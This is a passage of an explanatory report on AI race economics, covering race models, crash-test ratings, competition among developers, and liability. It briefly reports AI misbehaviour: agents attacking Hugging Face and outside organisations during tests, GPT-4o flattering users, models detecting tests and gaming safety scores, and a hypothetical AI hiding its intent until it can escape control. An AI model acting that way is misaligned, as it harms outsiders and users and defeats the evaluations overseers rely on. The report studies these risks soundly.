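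In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because the firms spend some of them on it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a government might instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Any gain in safety would have to be weighed against the usual disadvantages of a concentrated market, such as higher prices.

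An earlier model of reckless competition by one of the same researchers, Polborn (2025), gave a different result about the number of competitors. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. The most reckless competitor determines how far all of them go. Rivalry adds danger in the models, but they differ on whether a fifth competitor makes it worse. A government therefore could not assume it knew how breaking up a large AI company, or merging two small ones, would affect safety.

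### Releasing too early or too late

Competition can also lead companies to wait too long. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if both products prove safe.

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $10 billion in profit in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that their products share a dangerous flaw, in which case the products earn nothing and selling them in the first period costs $45 billion in damages. Firms that release at the same time split profits and damages equally. Testing for one period would reveal the flaw with certainty. If both firms wait, each expects $4 billion. If only one releases early and then keeps 70% of the market, it expects $4.6 billion and its rival expects $2.4 billion. If both release early, each expects $3.5 billion.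 Each firm therefore does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, but when both do so, each expects less than if both had waited.

With a smaller first-mover advantage, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the early firm keeps only 60% of the market, it gets $3.8 billion by releasing alone, less than the $4 billion it would get if both firms waited. But if its rival releases early, a firm gets $3.2 billion by waiting and $3.5 billion by releasing too. It is therefore stable for both firms to wait or for both to rush. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to FOMO, the fear of missing out. In this case, trustworthy information about a rival's plans could prevent the race.

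Too few firms enter when tests reveal little and both firms would learn from a release. This happens in a version of the example where testing finds nothing, the possible damages are $70 billion and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. If both firms released early and withdrew the product if it proved dangerous, each would expect to gain $1 billion. But each would gain $3.2 billion by letting the other take the risk and entering afterwards. A firm that went first alone would expect to lose $1.2 billion, so neither releases anything and customers never get the product.

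Choi and colleagues find that premature release becomes more likely as rival systems become more alike. A head start matters only if the rival's product is also safe, since otherwise the firm would have the market to itself anyway. Many AI systems derive from a few underlying models, so they are likely to share the same faults. At higher levels of risk, the problem changes from premature release to too little entry, and at very high levels no firm would release early even without competition.

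The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so it applies only to reversible harms, as does Gans's argument for early release. Even for these harms, a firm that would choose the right release date on its own may release too early when it has a competitor.

### When rivals can watch each other

Firms in these models make only one or two decisions, whereas real labs can respond to one another month by month. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up or slow down their technological progress at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

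Suppose, as a made-up example, that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety knowledge improves at half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety knowledge, each gives up profit growth of 5% a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10%. When racing ahead of safety knowledge carries a yearly risk of disaster below 5%, both firms race. Above 10%, an endless race is not stable because each firm gains by slowing down, at least for a while, even if the other does not. Between 5% and 10%, each firm slows down if it expects the other to, and races otherwise.

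A risk of 5% a year adds up to about a 40% chance of disaster over ten years, and firms interested only in profit would still accept it. Faster safety research lowers the danger of any given technology and reduces the growth that firms sacrifice by waiting for that research. If safety knowledge advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1% and 2%.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A lab's internal models may be well ahead of those it sells, so a firm that breaks an understanding can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose firms in the same example discount future profits at 12% a year. When the yearly risk is 5.5%, cooperation survives only if the rival discovers a secret advance within about a year and a half. At a risk of 7%, cooperation can survive even if discovery takes up to six and a half years, because the higher risk makes racing less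 attractive.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, on the contrary, that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a team that learns it is barely ahead can stay ahead only by cutting safety. If firms can keep adjusting, the same information also lets them respond when a rival slows down. Continued adjustment seems closer to how AI companies behave, since they release several models a year and change their plans in response to rivals.

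Even when firms can respond, more openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it. Both firms stop by a definite point if each immediately sees when the other stops, but they may both continue until disaster is certain if they find out very slowly.

They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being so reckless that it will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race to disaster. When trust is moderate, both may stop immediately, but somewhat better monitoring can undermine this outcome by tempting each firm to wait until the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is very fast. An inspection system that gave companies patchy or late information about one another might therefore do less good than its designers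 hoped, or even some harm.

### How much time a race could take away

Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster rivals might go than under a common rule. In the model, three labs advance from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and each decides how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance instead of one in three.

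| | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

These results describe a scenario, not a forecast. The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. Gan then assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, and calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. The model can therefore show what could explain labs racing this hard, but not that they do.

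The common rule maximises the three labs' combined profit. Like the agreement in the two-lab game, it does not count the losses of outsiders, who might want even more caution. It also leaves out the benefits to customers, who would wait more than four years longer for the most advanced AI. The best timeline for society could be longer or shorter than 69 months.

The labs move faster than the common pace because each competes for the prize and counts only a third of the danger its own research creates for the industry. Gan compares these two causes by calculating how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, a measure of danger that is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify the delay. A racing lab would need a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the contest, 0.5 from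 ignoring the danger to the other labs and 0.25 from impatience for profits.

In this scenario, ending the contest between labs would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger their research adds multiply each other's effects, so the share of the improvement due to each depends on which is removed first. If each lab first had to count all the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and ending the contest would account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. Making each lab answer for the danger it creates would therefore help a great deal, but would leave far more risk than a common rule.

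The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. Below about 12%, Gan's explanation of the race no longer works, because impatience and disregard for the danger to other labs are enough to make each lab use more than half of its computing power for research. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher.

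In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs instead of three, and 81% with four. This increase agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total.

Restraint by one lab does much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three. If the prize is small enough, a modest slowdown by one lab even makes the others speed up. Gan is therefore more pessimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what a single company can achieve. He also expects that the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it sets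 no limit on speed.

Safety research also loses some of its effect when labs are racing. If all three labs raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, each month of delay reduces the danger by less, so they put 75% into capability research instead of 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%. With the same safety research and a common rule, it would be 4%.

Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each lab would weigh the full danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, which would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use whatever was published. Gan's model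 covers only failures and loss of control, but published findings could also help people misuse AI. Labs that gain nothing by being ahead would also have little reason to pay for research, including research that would benefit people.

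## When competition rewards safer products

In the race models, a company that takes more care loses business, but many ordinary companies gain business by taking care, because customers avoid products that hurt them. If buyers of AI do the same, competition will make AI developers more careful. In the two-lab game, each lab would do better by being careful if customers distrusted hasty labs enough to remove nearly all the advantage of rushing.

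Customers push sellers toward safer products only if they bear the harm themselves, can see which product is safer and can switch to it. Suppose a safety feature adds $30 a year to the cost of supplying an AI agent and prevents $100 a year in expected damage. A client that bears all the damage, and knows it, will pay $30 more. If $80 of the damage falls on strangers, the feature is worth only $20 to the client, so no seller can recover the $30. If clients can't tell which agents have the feature, a seller can leave it out and charge the same price. And if moving to a new agent costs $500, a client that expects to use it for five years will stay with the unsafe one, since switching would save it only $70 a year, or $350 in total.

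### How rivalry between client firms can pay for safety

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, and those firms bear the consequences of its mistakes. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies. An agency's chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

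The companies decide in four steps. First, the provider chooses how much safety training to give the model. Next, each agency negotiates a fee with the provider. Each agency can then train its own version further on its own data. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and N is the total safety training behind the agency's version. The cost of accidents is b when the model has only its basic training, and β measures how quickly more training reduces that cost. When β is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of accidents. The provider's training counts for less in N than the agency's own, because general data fits the agency's work less well.

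A safer model lowers an agency's costs, so the agency can sell more, partly by taking customers from the other agencies. The agency gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. For example, Tsoy's formulas imply that with five agencies, a β of 1, and services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), each agency's model gets 53% more safety training than would maximise combined profit.

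When the benefit to customers of cheaper services is included, the best level of spending for society in this example is about 3.5% higher than the one the agencies choose. If their services were closer substitutes, at 0.8 on the same scale, the agencies would exceed the best level by 9%. Neither figure includes uncompensated harm to customers. Tsoy finds that including it can move the best level in either direction, because safety training also makes the service cheaper, and the extra sales bring more accidents.

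Adding competitors doesn't necessarily improve safety either. Increasing the number of agencies from two to five, with the other numbers unchanged, lowers each agency's level of training by 17%, as long as the agencies still do some training themselves. Each agency sells less, so it gains less from a lower cost per sale.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety training than its clients do. Its training improves every agency's chatbot, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gain from each negotiation, and the data's value to the agencies grows with the square root of its quantity. The provider then collects a quarter as much safety data as would be best for it and the agencies together. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains alone. As long as they still train their own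 versions, they make up the shortfall, so the chatbots are just as safe but training costs more than necessary. If they rely entirely on the provider, the shortfall can lead to more accidents.

In Tsoy's analysis, competition among providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or from an open-weight model, lowers provider fees but does not raise spending on safety. The care comes from competition between travel agencies. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider would also change only the fees. A minimum safety standard never lowers safety in the model, but a very strict one can make the technology unprofitable to use or supply.

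Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes and covers common errors that become steadily rarer with more training. It has no prize for finishing first, and Tsoy assumes that AI does not let one client drive the others out of business. The model therefore doesn't contradict the race models. A provider could have good reason to stop its chatbot from giving bad refund advice and still take too little care over its most dangerous capabilities.

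### What crash-test ratings changed

The car industry shows what can happen when outsiders publish comparable safety scores. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, began rating cars in 1995 with a test that simulates a head-on collision between two similar cars at 40 miles per hour. It wanted manufacturers to exceed federal standards. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, most vehicles did badly at first, but all now earn the top rating in that test.

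Buyers appear to have responded to the scores, though estimates of the size of the response vary widely. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) describes surveys of dealers after the results of a new test came out. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more of the well-rated S60 in the week after the announcement than in the week before. Sales of the well-rated Subaru Forester rose 14%, while those of the Jeep Patriot, which got the lowest rating, fell 2%. One week's sales can change for many reasons, and the surveys relied on dealers' own reports. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, surveyed the Subaru and Jeep dealers at least a month after the announcement.

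*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) provides a better test. The IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well enough across several tests, and it changes the required results from year to year, so cars with the same results may win the award in one year but not in another. Duong and Scott used this variation in data on new cars registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019. They found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%, enough to lift a typical market share from 0.6% to 0.66%. The estimate includes the effect of manufacturers and dealers advertising the award.

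How information reaches buyers also matters. When an American television programme broadcast the institute's crash tests, neither market shares nor carmakers' share prices changed measurably. An award, by contrast, gives buyers one simple signal when they choose a car and gives manufacturers something to advertise.

Manufacturers have changed their cars in response to safety scores. They were at first very hostile to the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which awards stars for safety. According to the European Commission, they said the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Cars began to earn four stars in 1997, and some manufacturers now advertise their ratings. In 2008 the Nissan Navara, a popular pick-up, got one star. Euro NCAP (2009) reports that Nissan recalled and updated all the vehicles, which raised the score to three.

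ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, found that the average car earned two stars for occupant protection when the rating programme began, while 90% of the new cars tested in 2008 earned four or five. It credits both stricter legal standards and manufacturers' efforts to meet demand for safer cars. The ratings therefore operated above a legal minimum, and the trend alone can't show how much of the improvement came from regulation and how much from demand.

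### How many lives the ratings saved

A better crash-test score matters only if it means fewer deaths. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the improvements saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. They compared death rates in vehicles with good and lower ratings, then calculated how many people would have died if the share of rated vehicles with good ratings had stayed where it was when each test began.

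For belted occupants in side crashes, for instance, death rates were 47% lower in vehicles with good ratings. Suppose the share of such vehicles rose from 10% to 90%, and 1,000 of these occupants died in one year. The method implies that about 1,650 would have died if the share had stayed at 10%, so the improvement saved about 650 lives.

The researchers work for the institute whose programme they evaluate, and the study is a preprint. It doesn't adjust for drivers' age or sex or for vehicle weight, although most of its estimates of how well the ratings predict survival are close to those of earlier studies that did. It tries to exclude the effect of airbags and electronic stability control by comparing vehicles that already have them. But it assumes that the share of good vehicles would never have grown without the ratings, which probably makes the total too high. On the other hand, the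 study leaves out any improvements to vehicles that the institute never rated.

The institute compares the value of the lives saved, $538 billion, with the $600 million that insurers have contributed to it and an affiliated institute over the years. The ratio is nearly 900 to 1, but it leaves out what manufacturers spent on stronger cars, so it doesn't measure the return on the whole effort.

Earlier studies also support a link between ratings and survival, but less clearly. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) found that better-rated vehicles generally had lower driver death rates, though not in every group of vehicles. In head-on collisions between a vehicle rated good and one rated poor, the odds of dying were 74% lower for the driver of the better one. Across all crashes between such vehicles, the estimate was 34%,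 and the data were also compatible with no difference. VCU News (2007) describes a study in which economists David Harless and George Hoffer compared repeated tests of the same line of vehicles to reduce the effect of differences between drivers. They urged caution about their findings on the institute's ratings because they had few vehicle lines to compare.

### People outside the car

The market did much less for pedestrians, who don't choose the car that hits them. Euro NCAP rated cars separately for protecting occupants and pedestrians, and buyers could see both scores. Most manufacturers reached four or five stars for adult occupants, but van Ratingen, the programme's secretary general, noted that 67% of the cars tested in 2007 and 2008, excluding the 2008 pick-ups and vans, got only two for pedestrians. The difference suggests that information alone does little when the harm falls on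 someone other than the buyer.

In 2009, Euro NCAP combined the scores into one rating, so a car had to protect pedestrians reasonably well to earn five stars. Euro NCAP (2010) reported that pedestrian protection was getting much more attention within a year, and raised the pedestrian score required for five stars from 25% to 40%. The Audi A4, one of the best performers of 2009, scored 93% for adult occupants but 39% for pedestrians, just below the new threshold. Because buyers wanted highly rated cars, the combined rating gave manufacturers a commercial reason to protect people who weren't their customers.

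More accurate information can even make third parties less safe. Duong and Scott estimate that, in a collision, an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of a death in the other by 0.034 percentage points, or about 31% of the average risk. The ratings don't account for this effect because the tests simulate collisions between cars of equal weight. If the ratings gave cars credit for weight, buyers would know their own risk more accurately, but they would also buy heavier cars, adding about 7 pounds for every 100 pounds that other cars gained. The extra deaths would initially cost up to $215 million.

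Whoever designs an AI scorecard could face the same choice about what to include. Companies will pay for an agent that doesn't lose their files, but an agent that always obeys its owner may harm other people. A score that combined reliability with safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks could give developers a reason to improve both, if buyers cared about the score.

Manufacturers also concentrate on what a test measures. Euro NCAP first tested seats for whiplash in 2008. Only five of 25 seats performed well, and some of the worst were in cars that had earned five stars for occupant protection earlier that year. The IIHS introduced a new frontal test in 2012 after investigating how people were still dying in cars with good ratings. In 2017 it added a passenger-side version to make sure manufacturers improved both sides.

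### Whether the AI race has improved alignment

AI developers now have automated tests that serve a purpose somewhat like crash tests. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the rush to release models has improved these tests. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. A company that wants to launch soon has a strong reason to find bad behaviour quickly, so competition encourages it to invest in methods for finding it.

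Rinehart's main example is Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one AI model holds long, realistic conversations with another and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A third model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says this gives researchers a score they can work to improve, which they didn't have before. Rinehart reports that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI behaved substantially better on these tests over 2025, while becoming more capable. Models from xAI did not follow this pattern.

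If the tools cut the time needed to reach a given level of safety, they lower the safety tax, and a company in a race can take more care. But xAI, the exception, faced the same rivals as the other companies, which weakens the claim that competition caused the others' better results. Those results may owe more to what the companies' leaders and researchers wanted. The scores also improved while alignment research was advancing for other reasons, and nobody can observe how fast it would have advanced without the race.

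A good score on Petri is also weaker evidence of safety than a good crash-test result, because an AI model, unlike a car, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. When a company trains its models to improve their scores, they may learn to do well in the tested conversations without becoming safer in others, just as a car may protect its driver in only some kinds of crash.

Rinehart accepts that the measurements are imperfect. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance what will make a technology safe, so society has to find out by building, testing and correcting. On this view, stopping would keep society from learning how to manage the danger. Like Gans's case for learning through use, this argument applies only to mistakes that people can undo. Rinehart also warns that the improvement of 2025 may not continue in much more capable models.

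### Anthropic's race to the top

Dario Amodei claims that one company's responsible practices can spread to its rivals. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it because they want the same recruits, customers and reputation. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

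Recruitment is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some practice they approved of. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs among customers and in the media. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

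A company that needs to recruit skilled researchers may pay for precautions that no customer would buy. Such researchers are scarce, they understand the technology better than most customers do, and many of them care about harm to strangers.

The evidence for this comes mostly from Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, points out that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He thinks the results are still usually good.

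In at least one recent case, OpenAI copied a promise from Anthropic, which had said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz doubts that either company has given evaluators all of that access, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. This suggests that rivals may copy an announcement more readily than the more burdensome part of a practice.

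Copying also removes the advantage that made the practice profitable. If Anthropic attracts better researchers by testing its models for longer, it loses that advantage when OpenAI tests for just as long. A company interested only in profit would prefer precautions that are hard to imitate, and would have little reason to encourage rivals to copy it. The strategy therefore works only if the leading company wants something besides profit, or if the rewards are large enough to make the practice worthwhile before rivals catch up.

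Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, its progress also speeds up the whole field. He argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite mistakes, and that the company has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom very real and asks for legislation.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic takes part in both races, encouraging others to build superintelligence sooner as well as to copy its precautions. The trade-off might be worthwhile if those precautions were enough to control the danger, but he considers them badly inadequate, so the whole industry could adopt them and still be unsafe. He adds that a company could pursue the strategy from second place, since Amodei himself thinks it works to some extent from behind. The disagreement depends on how much safer the copied practices make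 everyone and how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because Anthropic is ahead, neither of which either man measures.

### How customers reacted to the incidents of 2026

The incidents of July 2026 gave customers a chance to punish AI companies for carelessness. The evaluator METR reported that, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

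Neither company's total revenue was obviously hurt. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the quarter that included the attack, and Anthropic's was higher still. Anthropic's shares rose more than 30% when they began trading later in the year. Press coverage linked OpenAI's stagnation in the autumn to the disappointing debut of its model GPT-6.2.

These totals can't show how much customers cared. The two largest rivals both had an incident in the same month, so switching from one to the other would not clearly have improved a customer's safety. New models, price changes and fast-growing demand for programming agents also affected sales then. Some customers may have stayed because they had long contracts, or because their agents had learned their ways of working. The attacks hit organisations other than the models' paying customers, so even well-informed customers may have seen little reason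 to leave.

Asking business buyers whether they value safety would not show how much it affects what they buy. In a 2010 poll cited by the IIHS, 86% of American drivers said safety was very important when buying a car, yet Duong and Scott found that a safety award changed sales by about 11%. People can sincerely want safety and still choose a product mainly for its price or performance. A convincing study of AI would compare similar clients of several developers before and after an incident, or use a rating whose threshold changed while the models stayed the same.

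Customers may also favour precautions whose effects they notice. They notice immediately when a model wrongly refuses a request, so Anthropic could advertise that Fable 5.2 does this less often, but they would rarely notice if a safeguard had become weaker.

### When users prefer the worse design

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It praised poor ideas, reinforced people's anger and doubts, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

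In May 2025, OpenAI explained how users' approval had contributed to the problem. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. In a trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results.

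ChatGPT's users bore much of the harm themselves and could have switched to another chatbot. They could also see a difference between the two versions, but many preferred the worse one. Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels at the time, while the harm from bad advice may appear weeks later, and they may never connect it to the chatbot. Stronger competition for users' approval would make this kind of mistake more tempting.

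The flattery was so blatant that users noticed it and shared examples, and public criticism led OpenAI to correct it quickly. A milder version might have pleased people without attracting attention. Businesses may be harder to flatter, since a company that uses AI to check contracts eventually learns which ones were faulty. A developer could measure whether individual users still valued the advice a month later, but a more agreeable rival would be competing for them in the meantime.

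## Liability and insurance

Customers have little reason to leave a developer whose system harms only strangers. Liability lets those strangers sue for compensation. A firm that expects to pay for more of the harm will take more of the precautions that society would want, and it can choose whichever are cheaper, such as testing for longer or limiting what an agent may do. This freedom is useful when methods change faster than legislators can write rules.

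Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung want liability law mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should have the leading role because it directly addresses the main problem, the risk that developers impose on others.

### Negligence and strict liability

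Under a negligence rule, a victim must prove that the defendant took less than reasonable care. One common test is whether the defendant skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. American law reserves this rule for activities that are uncommon and dangerous even when done with care. Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

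If courts knew everything, either negligence or strict liability would lead a developer to take each worthwhile precaution. In practice, a judge can't easily tell whether another month of red-teaming was worth its cost, and may never hear of a safer training method that the developer chose not to explore. Strict liability leaves these calculations to the developer, which knows more. It also makes the developer pay for harm that occurs despite all reasonable care, which may persuade it not to release a system at all.

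*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reviews research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses that use their systems, especially as the systems become more autonomous. The same researchers are unsure how much innovation stricter liability would discourage, or how much it would slow the adoption of safer technologies.

### How large the damages must be to end a race

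In the two-lab game, neither lab owes outsiders anything after a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a court orders any lab that rushed to pay damages of L, split equally if both rushed. If B is careful, A gains $26.2 billion by rushing but accepts a 6% chance of paying L, so it prefers care once L exceeds about $437 billion. If B rushes, A has a 10% chance of paying half of L if it rushes too, so it prefers care once L exceeds $524 billion.

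The table gives A's expected profit in billions of dollars.

| A's choice and the damages | If B is careful | If B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 49 | 18.8 |
| A rushes, no damages | 75.2 | 45 |
| A rushes, damages of 480 | 46.4 | 21 |
| A rushes, damages of 600 | 39.2 | 15 |
| A rushes, damages of 10,000, but each lab can pay only 200 | 63.2 | 25 |

If damages are $480 billion, each lab is careful as long as it expects the other to be, and at $600 billion it is careful whatever the other does. Both sums are a small fraction of the $10 trillion that outsiders would lose, so damages can end this race without covering all the harm.

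But if each lab can pay only $200 billion, rushing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, even if the court awards fifty times as much. The labs are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages a court could award and so are not fully deterred by them. A catastrophe makes this worse by destroying the profits that might have compensated the victims. Weil observes in his Noema essay that once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting worse.

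The damages in this example work like a negligence rule, because a careful lab pays nothing. Under strict liability, a careful lab would also pay for any catastrophe it caused, so it would save less by being careful. If each lab accounts for one percentage point of risk when careful and five when rushing, damages would have to exceed $655 billion to stop the race. But strict liability would encourage labs that are already careful to take further precautions. The additional $2 billion precaution that the two labs refused in the original game would become worthwhile to them at damages of just over $100 billion. Under negligence they would still refuse it, unless courts came to regard it as part of reasonable care.

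### Why a firm should sometimes pay less than the full harm

Damages can also be too high. According to Choi and colleagues, a lone developer chooses the right release date when harm and benefit spill over to others in the same proportion. The same condition determines the right liability. Let D be the total harm, L the developer's liability, B its profit and C the customers' surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay). Then (D − L)/L must equal C/B, so L should be D/(1 + C/B).

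Suppose a safe product would bring the firm a profit of 40 and others a surplus of 60, while an unsafe one would do harm of 1,000. The right liability is 400, because the firm receives 40% of the benefit and should bear the same share of the harm. Society gains 100 if the product is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't, so release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 9.1%. A firm that stands to gain 40 or lose 400 has the same threshold. A firm liable for the full 1,000 would release the product only if the chance of harm were below 3.8%, and so would hold back some products worth releasing.

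Under this rule, victims recover less than half of their losses, so a government that wanted to compensate them fully would need another source of money. The rule also requires a court to know the customers' surplus, which nobody can observe directly. A firm worth 300 could not pay even the reduced sum.

With two firms, liability at this level would align their combined interests with society's, but each could still profit from getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend also reducing the first-mover advantage and making AI systems less alike, for instance by supporting open-weight models and giving academics more computing power. They add that governments may need to regulate risky releases directly where the fear of missing out drives the race. However, open-weight models are also dangerous because nobody can recall them after release.

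### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for the risk of harms that would bankrupt them. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Under his proposal, courts would charge developers for this risk in advance by awarding punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) in cases about smaller accidents.

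Suppose a fault in a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. A court will probably hear only about the accident, so it would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to make the developer expect to pay $100 million for the catastrophic risk. These numbers are invented, and a real court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

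An award like this would be hard to obtain under current American law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles: plaintiffs must prove negligence, and punitive damages are tightly limited. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A limit of nine times would allow only $900 million in this example.

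Developers might also respond by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Replying to a reader who raised this problem, Weil agrees that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warning signs, and proposes basing punitive damages on how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. A chatbot's false statement about a local business would then lead to little or no punitive damages, while an agent that escaped from a test and attacked an outside company might lead to very large ones.

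The proposal still depends on smaller accidents happening first. Weil concedes that liability probably won't deter a disaster that is unlikely to produce near misses, and he is not sure that any politically feasible policy would do much about such risks. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape human control would pose this kind of risk.

### Liability when a disaster would strike every competitor

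In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan calculates how much liability would stop a race between two countries to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost of I and, if its system is safe, wins a prize of V. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose D. Waiting doesn't protect a country from the other's mistake, so D doesn't affect the choice between going first and second.

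Suppose I is $10 billion, D is $1,000 billion, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. Each country will try to deploy first if the prize is above $11 billion, although deployment has a negative expected value for the winner unless the prize exceeds $122 billion. Tan calls the range between $11 billion and $122 billion the suicide region. If the losses of both countries are counted, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above $233 billion. A larger D widens the suicide region because it lowers the expected value of deployment without making it any safer to wait.

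Liability removes this symmetry because only the country that deploys an unsafe system pays. Tan finds that a liability of 2D, or $2,000 billion here, would deter deployment unless the prize were above $233 billion. If the competitors were companies, the liability would have to be larger, because people outside both companies would also suffer.

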